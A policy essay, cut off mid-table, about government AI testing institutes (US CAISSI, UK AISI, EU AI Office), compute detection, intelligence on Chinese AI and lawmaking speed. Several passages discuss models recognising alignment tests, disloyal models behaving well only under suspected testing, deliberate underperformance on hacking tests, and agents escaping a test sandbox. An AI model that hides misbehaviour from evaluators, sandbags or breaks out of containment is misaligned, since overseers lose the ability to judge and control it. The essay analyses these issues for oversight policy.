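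Testers have to guess what a model might be able to do, build a task that would reveal it, and work out whether a failure means the model lacks the ability or they asked in the wrong way. People who are good at this can usually earn more at a lab. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI pays less than the private sector but has still brought top technical talent into government. Experts also leave government for labs. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of US AISI, stepped down in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

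The specialists need enough computing power to run a model many times, and sometimes to train it further. In *AI 2027*, an outside evaluator discovers how dangerous Agent-3-mini is only after training it on biological data. The specialists also need secure facilities to protect the model from theft and to contain it during hacking tests. OpenAI's agents reached the outside world during such a test in July 2026.

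Some tests require classified knowledge. A chemist without a security clearance can check a model's answers on nerve agents against the published literature, but can't tell whether they include a step that governments keep secret. CAISSI, the US testing centre in the Commerce Department, leads only unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. For classified ones, it has to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies.

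Evaluators also need enough time with a model. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still gave a wide range for how much research had accelerated. The White House's voluntary framework gives the government at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. A month is probably enough to run existing tests, but it may not be enough to develop one for an ability nobody expected.

Finally, testers have to be free to report bad news, because a minister who dislikes an agency's findings could suppress them even if the agency has excellent staff and months of access.

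### CAISSI's first three years

The Commerce Department created US AISI in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was short of money. Goldman cites a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation that found NIST was understaffed in key technology areas and many of its buildings were below acceptable standards.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of security standards at the time, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre still continued to test models, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million for it.

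Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director and replaced him within days. Mitchell's sources said the department picked somebody else while Burns was still being hired. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, cites a *Washington Post* report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of its models. Unnamed officials also told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. All three accounts could be true. If the *Post* is right, Burns lost the job because of the experience that best qualified him to judge frontier models. A government that routinely rejected people for such experience would exclude many of those who know most about these models.

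His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. In May the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, in addition to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. US officials had therefore examined many more models than the centre's published reports covered.

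Part of the work then moved towards the security agencies, starting on 2 June, when Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a role. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used them to warn companies about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

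The halt may not have been complete. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the *Journal*'s report. But GLM-5.2 is a foreign model with public weights, so outsiders learn nothing from its assessment about what the centre has found in unreleased American models.

Congress considered giving the centre more money that month. The House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would give it a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much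 the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew the removal of the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

If each specialist costs roughly $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, a budget of $10 million would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computers or secure rooms. With $100 million, the centre could employ 100 and still have $75 million for everything else.

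Fall resigned in July after about three months, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to Mullick (2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*), Arvind Raman took over.

By October the centre had its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, says the administration was planning that month to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems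 with the Commerce Department.

The White House could use more AI expertise. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that several people left around June, including two of the main architects of the administration's AI policy and Cairncross's head of policy. It also reports a dispute in which Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

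In November the Associated Press examined the result in a report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director. It had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding, but outsiders are unlikely to notice one if the centre doesn't publish.

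### Britain's testers and their missing powers

The Associated Press reports that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which would put the British institute's budget at roughly $80 million. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has used its money and staff to find dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

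But the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs stress that the institute is not a regulator and warn that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". A law could solve only part of the problem, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction.

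UK AISI has little control over its own access to new models. In September 2026, the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access resumed after 17 days, but a delay of that length would have used up more than half of a 30-day testing period. The UK government has the better-funded testers, yet it depends on the permission of the US government, which has authority over the companies.

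UK AISI has had more freedom to report bad news. On 30 November its two directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this passage, the letter's main conclusion, to a parliamentary committee (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The letter also said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

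Burnham had asked for the letter to be published, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The letter supported his call for an international agreement on AI safety, so its publication doesn't prove that the institute could publish a finding that embarrassed him. Still, unlike the president in *AI 2027*, Burnham could get advice from government scientists who had tested Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's models. He spoke to the heads of both companies that weekend and could compare their answers with the scientists'.

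The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that the other two lack.

| | CAISSI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff and pay | "Tiny", with no permanent director since July 2026 | Strong technical staff, on less than private-sector pay | Commission employees, on EU pay scales |
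| Access to models | Voluntary; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | Voluntary; includes unreleased models and versions with safeguards off | By legal demand, for models on the European market |
| Legal powers | Cannot compel access | Cannot compel access | Can demand documents, test models if those are insufficient, and fine companies that refuse |
| Publishing | Reportedly told to stop in June 2026 | Publishes test results and its November warning | Must protect trade secrets |

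Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar institutes, and several national institutes use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software.

### Tests of hacking and tests of behaviour

The best recent evidence of UK AISI's technical skill is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for a model to attack. The range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The institute has since built several tougher ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence.

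The hardest is Zero Energy. The institute gave it stronger security controls and planted no way in, so a model had to find weaknesses the testers didn't know about. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models beat it. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

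Twelve runs is a small sample, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78 per cent, it would succeed in all twelve less than one time in twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which shows that the range was hard enough to separate the two generations of models.

Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. The models' cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The public can't use the versions the institute tested, but a thief who stole the weights, or a lab's own staff, might not face those safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

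GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run, so its 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. Running the models was cheap, but people who could design a realistic network and understand how a model had broken into it were scarce. They will have to do that work again soon, because a range that both models beat every time can't show which is better. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer".

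If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Tests of a model's loyalty or honesty are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

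The figure limits what officials can learn from good behaviour, though a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and the figure doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is disloyal, and that a disloyal model would misbehave only when it didn't suspect a test. If such a model suspected a test 96 per cent of the time, one test without misbehaviour would lower their estimate to about 9.6 per cent.

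A hundred tests would be more informative in principle, since the disloyal model would fail to recognize about four of them as tests. But it might have little to gain from misbehaving in those four, and then it would pass them too. Testers could make the test scenarios more realistic or examine the model's internal activity, as OpenBrain's researchers do with Agent-4.

Hacking tests have a similar weakness, because a model might fail on purpose. Testing is therefore better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* had to answer the harder question of whether Agent-4 was safe to keep using. A well-staffed institute could have told the committee how well Agent-4 could hack, but might have been nearly as unsure about Agent-4's loyalties as OpenBrain's own researchers were.

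Rob van der Veer, a security specialist whom Goldman quotes, supports testing models but advises people to design systems "as if the model can still fail". His advice is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. It is more useful to a hospital that uses a chatbot than to a lab whose AI is designing its own successor.

### Should security agencies do the testing?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the federal government should build its own capacity to assess AI and prepare for emergencies. Many people who disagree about AI's future could accept this. A government that expects a fast takeover needs specialists to recognise one, and Narayanan and Kapoor's approach needs technical staff to audit AI in medicine and finance. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, has called the federal government's AI centre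 underfunded compared with its foreign counterparts, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase its funding. People agree much less about which part of the government should have the specialists.

The administration has been building much of its capacity in the military and intelligence agencies. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, ordering them to adopt AI faster. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes accompanying plans for high-security computing facilities and an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships would include joint red-teaming, in which testers attack a system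 to find its weaknesses, and help with vetting staff.

A reserve could help in an emergency. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, several dozen outside researchers find the evidence against Agent-4, and OpenBrain has to recruit them after the crisis has begun. A government with a list of suitable people with security clearances could send them in within days. But the memorandum mainly concerns military use and protecting American AI from theft. If the government filled the reserve with cyberwarfare experts, it would repeat the mistake of the fictional officials who saw Agent-2 only as a weapon.

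Security agencies have advantages as testers because they already have classified knowledge, cleared staff and protected buildings. Secrecy can also be useful, since publishing the details of a successful hacking test could help criminals. Budd, who wants CAISSI to publish, also praises the NSA's expertise and would like the two to work together.

The main objection to secrecy is that it removes outside checks. The Federation of American Scientists made this complaint about the NSA's role under the executive order. Outside reviewers can find weak arguments, as METR did in Anthropic's February risk report. If a classified NSA assessment relied on a similarly weak argument, the congressional intelligence committees could ask about it, but they would need their own specialists to recognise it.

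Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she worries that the administration wants to own evaluations as "another political tool". Her concern also applies to a civilian agency that answers to the White House, as CAISI increasingly does.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. According to Fudan University's account, it has continued to use Mythos Preview. The model's ability to find vulnerabilities is valuable in cyber operations, but the NSA also has to assess that ability as a danger under the executive order. An agency that wants a capability for itself may be slow to recommend that a company delay or weaken it. The senior defence officials on the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* are in a similar position.

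If the government kept both a classified centre and a civilian one with the right to publish, some of the checks would remain. Researchers could dispute the civilian results, and officials would know from a large disagreement between the two centres that one of them was wrong. CAISSI would need enough staff to reach its own conclusions, and the White House would have to let it announce them. Moving CAISSI's senior officials closer to the president could shorten the time between a worrying test result and a decision, as long as they can still tell him things he doesn't want to hear.

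## What intelligence agencies can learn about rival countries' AI

The US government can ask OpenAI, but not a Chinese company, for a model it hasn't released. This hardly seems to matter in *AI 2027*. At the story's turning point, OpenBrain's executives oppose a slowdown because DeepCent is two months behind, and *AI 2027* shows no one on the Oversight Committee disputing the figure. If the gap had been eight months, OpenBrain could have paused for several months and probably stayed ahead, and a couple of committee members might have voted differently.

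In the story, China knows far more about OpenBrain than the United States knows about DeepCent. Chinese spies have worked inside OpenBrain for years. When Beijing decides to steal Agent-2, its hackers use an insider's credentials to copy the model in under two hours, taking one fragment from each of about 25 servers. One spy stays until August and passes on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. The story mentions no American source inside DeepCent. Much of China's computing power is in a guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant, cut off from outside networks, and American cyberattacks on it do no serious immediate damage.

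Washington could still know roughly how far behind DeepCent is, because American officials know which model China stole and when. If they also know how many chips DeepCent has, they can estimate how fast it has improved the model since. But the estimate would be wrong if DeepCent made a breakthrough of its own, or if the last spy had sent home a discovery worth several months of research. Both halves of the asymmetry can therefore be true, but "two months" would be the middle of a wide range, and the people quoting it want to continue AI development.

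There is some real-world evidence that China can spy on American AI companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study whose unredacted version circulated in the Trump White House, found AI data centres vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to Perrigo's article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. This doesn't prove that Chinese spies have penetrated them. The public has no comparable evidence about American spies in Chinese labs, since spies who avoid detection aren't put on trial.

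### What leaves a trace

Large data centres are the easiest evidence to find, because their chillers or cooling towers look out of place on buildings of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of detection methods by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, reports that satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for some 10,000 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip whose speed is the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. Josh Clymer, who wrote the takeover story about U3, built a program that recognises data centres from above. It found every site over 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

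An analyst can learn from such images where a site is, when construction began, and roughly how much heat it gives off. Open sources add names and owners. Strider, a private intelligence company, and a non-profit partner documented a Chinese programme to build more than 250 specialised AI data centres (Strider, 2025). But an analyst cannot tell from any of this whether a site is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

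Chip sales leave records, though smugglers try to hide theirs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, which Epoch AI puts at about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. China's legal supply would then be around 1.2 million, and its total between 1.5 and 2.8 million. Even an analyst who had counted every legal chip would be unsure of the total by a factor of almost two.

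*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel gives the United States about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. The count includes only known machines, so it would miss any that a country had kept secret.

Gathering intelligence on chips was apparently not a top priority for American agencies in mid-2025, when CNAS (2025) suggested making it one. By February 2026, Washington had agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned that the conditions on those sales would be difficult to audit once the chips arrived, and asked whether the intelligence agencies were now best placed to support the controls.

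Algorithms are much harder to observe. A new training method may be a few lines of code, or an idea that one researcher can explain to another in conversation. Analysts can read what Chinese labs publish and download the models they release, but a method or model kept inside the company produces no heat signature or customs records. Analysts can sometimes learn something when publication stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. If a Chinese lab that had always published its methods stopped doing so, an American analyst could draw a similar conclusion, but wouldn't learn what the lab had found.

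To learn that, an agency needs an intercepted message or a person on the inside. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, argued in March 2026 that AI will make human sources more important because it will flood the world with technical data and disinformation and may make electronic communication less secure.

### From 120 megawatts to a training run

Electricity is the evidence that analysts can most easily turn into a number. Take the campus that the company Envision is building in Inner Mongolia. Its first phase has a capacity of 120 MW and took less than a year to build, according to Linford (2026), in *China built an AI campus's first phase*, who relays a report by industry analysts who toured the site. Suppose satellite images of the cooling equipment and power lines suggest that it is drawing all 120 MW. The number of chips is then

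chips = (power drawn × share used for AI) ÷ (overhead × power per chip)

where overhead is the ratio of the site's total electricity use to what the servers use.

The power per chip depends on the hardware. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that an H100 uses about 1 kilowatt (kW) in practice, including its share of the server's power. Newer Nvidia hardware can do the same work for about 0.66 kW. The table's low case assumes a less efficient chip that needs 2 kW. Parshall adds 60 per cent for cooling a small cluster with ordinary air conditioning. The low case uses this figure because a purpose-built site should need less. The other values are illustrative.

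| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power drawn | 120 MW | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| Share used for AI | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Overhead | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2 kW | 1 kW | 0.66 kW |
| H100-equivalents | 19,000 | 74,000 | 165,000 |
| Computing operations in a 90-day training run | 0.6 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 |

The last row assumes that every chip works on a single model and runs at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. An H100's maximum speed is 989 trillion operations a second.

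The highest estimate is almost nine times the lowest, even though the analyst knew the power draw exactly. The type of chip accounts for a factor of three, more than either of the other assumptions. A shipping record or a photograph of one rack showing that the site used H100s would narrow the range to between 37,500 and 109,000, which would help more than any improvement in measuring the electricity.

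Estimating a model's abilities from computing power adds more uncertainty. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms currently become about three times more efficient each year. A lab whose methods were a year ahead could therefore match the middle site's results with about 25,000 chips. To infer a two-month lag from a photograph of the power plant, Washington would also have to know how good DeepCent's algorithms were, which a photograph can't show.

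### DeepSeek and the estimates since

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump said the release should be a wake-up call for American industry.

It is hard to know how surprised the intelligence agencies were, because their assessments from that month are classified. That May, Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said China was doing better than Americans thought and added, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). He was giving his own view, and the commission advises Congress and isn't an intelligence agency.

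Much of the surprise was avoidable. DeepSeek had shown a preview of R1 in November 2024, and in December it published a detailed public paper on V3, the model R1 was built on. As far as the public record shows, the failure was in judging open evidence, which more spying wouldn't have fixed. DeepSeek was more secretive about its hardware. It reported using 2,048 chips for V3's final training run, while outside estimates of its total stock went as high as 50,000.

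The government has since tested Chinese models after their release. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model was ahead on nearly all of them, most clearly in software engineering and hacking. In May 2026 the centre estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Recorded Future, a security company, had estimated in 2025 that the gap was three to six months and shrinking. That estimate drew on benchmarks, user ratings and expert opinion, so the two figures aren't directly comparable and don't show that the gap grew.

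Both figures compare public models, but the Oversight Committee needed to compare unreleased ones. Suppose the measured lag is eight months. If the American lab had used its model internally for four months before release and the Chinese lab for one, the real gap between the projects would be 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 months. If the American lab had waited one month and the Chinese lab six, the gap would be 8 + 1 − 6 = 3 months. Kuiken's advice to assume that China's best models are hidden means planning for the second case.

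Official threat assessments contain more about China's aims than about its unreleased models. In an assessment published in March 2025, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, but they did not estimate China's lag in unreleased models. China could gain that influence by having the best model or the most widely used one.

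Lohn (2026), in testimony to Kuiken's commission, warned against assuming that China shares the American fixation on the most advanced systems. He pointed out that the United States had loosened its chip controls late in 2025, yet the commerce secretary had just told the Senate that China hadn't bought any of the newly permitted chips. The Chinese government apparently preferred to build up its own manufacturers, even if that meant shortages. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably have bought the chips. Smugglers were still bringing chips into China, but the lack of legal purchases counts against *AI 2027*, in which China's leader commits fully to the race in mid-2026.

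### Two Soviet programmes

American analysts had a similar problem in the 1940s. In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the probable date and about ten months before the earliest. On 20 September, the CIA repeated the old estimate in a paper.

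On 3 September 1949, a US Air Force weather plane collected radioactive dust over the Pacific from the first Soviet nuclear test, and Truman announced the test on the 23rd. Detecting the test took days, but predicting it was much harder, partly because analysts thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium and partly because they didn't know how much its spies had stolen. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy.

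This bears on the asymmetry in *AI 2027*. A country that estimates its rival's progress from the rival's own resources will underestimate it if the rival is also using stolen work and the theft goes undetected. The better China's spies are, the less Washington should trust its estimate of how far China lags. American agencies might not learn of their mistake even belatedly, because a successful training run leaves nothing like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

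The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for much longer. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its work under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments understood the programme's scale only after October 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a network that had been growing for about fifteen years and employed tens of thousands of people.

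Many of the Soviet buildings had been visible all along, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. It took a person to explain what the buildings were for. The purpose of a data centre is similarly hard to tell from the outside.

Both errors were underestimates, but analysts have also overestimated rivals. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap", until satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had predicted. Photographs could settle the question because missiles, unlike algorithms, are visible from above.

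### How small a secret project could be

Most recent research on detection assumes a treaty like the one in *Plan A*, which would give inspectors rights that spies lack. It is mostly about how large a secret data centre could be before somebody found it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes sites with 100,000 chips as easy to find and sites with 10,000 as probably fairly easy. It leaves open how easily sites with 1,000 could be found, and says detection may become quite difficult below 100. Locating a large site might take days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten largely agree about sites that nobody is trying to hide, but think a determined government might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. They use chip sales to estimate a limit on how many could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million AI chips they count worldwide, public records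 tie 15.7 million to an owner. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced.

A million is about 5 per cent of the total. In their summary of an interview about *Plan A*, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures can be true because a chip can be in a large building whose owner doesn't appear in public records. But the plan depends on governments tracing chips much better than outsiders have so far.

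A government could also hide its chips where satellites would not help find them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW, and notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors in that range, so a state might be able to generate the power secretly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an undersea site with 100,000 chips is technically feasible under demanding conditions. Maintenance might reveal such a site, however, and underground sites would be much easier to maintain. China already has an underwater AI computing centre off Hainan, though its existence is public (The Washington Times, 2025). The simplest option may be to hide chips at a declared site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a country could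 keep extra chips in a secret room or move them out of the inspectors' way during a visit.

Parshall is more optimistic about detecting small sites because he assumes access to the electricity grid. He considers clusters of just 16 H100s, which a cheat could spread over hundreds of buildings and link together to train one model. With cooling, each cluster would use about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households, and would run day and night, while most businesses close in the evening. In one sample of 796 larger buildings, only six used electricity about as steadily, so inspectors could visit the few that did.

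Utilities have already done something similar. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. They did so at some 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as one of Parshall's clusters. The power company compared the electricity it sent down each line with what its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

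A cheat could spread AI chips across a network of small clusters, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would in many scenarios need to make about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors do, around 30,000 a year. A single large cluster could be hidden in fewer places. One with 20,000 H100s would use 32 MW, and only about fifty American industrial sites are big enough to disguise that.

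Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100 kW site would go unnoticed among millions of ordinary customers. The disagreement is mostly about what a government can access. A government can read its own country's meters, and a treaty might let inspectors read another country's, but an American agency watching China without a treaty has to rely on satellites, spies and hacking. Parshall also excludes sites that generate their own power, and Envision's campus is wind-powered.

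The speed of detection matters as well as the size of the project. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader paused. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. Gan calculates that once this time falls below 6.9 months, in month 19 of the pause, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 32, which is still well short of the five-year pause in *Plan A*.

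Gan stresses that the numbers are illustrative, and several come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Still, they help show how quickly detection would need to work. In Gan's example, satellites that find a large site within weeks would leave time to respond. Parshall's search aims to find a hidden project within two years, which would be fast enough under a treaty that has slowed AI research but far too slow in Gan's example.

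David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that, until verification tools are ready, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

### A steering committee and a hotline

Congress has told the Pentagon to study foreign AI more systematically. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and most other members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and senior Pentagon officials. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section.

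The committee must assess how adversaries might use AI over various periods, including "any pursuit or development" of artificial general intelligence, and propose ways to defend against such uses. It must also forecast how the technology will develop and plan how the Pentagon would adopt systems more advanced than any that exist. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part that the public can read.

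The act gives somebody senior the job of judging foreign AI, a job no official clearly has in *AI 2027*, but it gives the committee no new means of collecting intelligence. The committee's members include the under secretary for intelligence, and the secretary can add other parts of the Pentagon, such as the NSA, but the act doesn't provide for members from the CIA or the Commerce Department's model testers. The committee has to meet only once every three months, which would be far too seldom at the pace of research in *AI 2027*. Its mandate ends on 31 December 2027, the month OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in the race ending.

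American officials can also ask their Chinese counterparts about AI directly. The two governments agreed at a summit in May 2026 to resume talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued such talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn about the United States in the same meetings.

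In September the US and Chinese governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). After President Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "Super Intelligence", with the next exchange due by November (ChinaTechNews, *US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

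On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the U.S.-China AI incident channel as a plan. The talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

A working channel between Washington and Beijing could save days in an emergency. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, a call from Washington might persuade Beijing that no American official had ordered it. But Washington would have to know about the attack first. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face intrusion, and until then the White House would have had nothing to report. A channel for incidents also wouldn't tell either side how advanced the other's secret models are, as long as those models cause no incidents.

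## How fast laws are made compared with AI progress

An official who learns of a dangerous model usually needs a law that authorizes them to order the company to change course. *AI 2027* gives Congress little role because it expects Congress to act too slowly. Governments have been writing rules for AI developers since 2021, long enough to show how slow they are.

### From proposal to duty

The table starts each clock when somebody formally introduced the measure and stops it when frontier developers first had to obey.

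| Measure | Introduced | Adopted | First duty on frontier developers | Introduction to duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 | None | Never | Dead |
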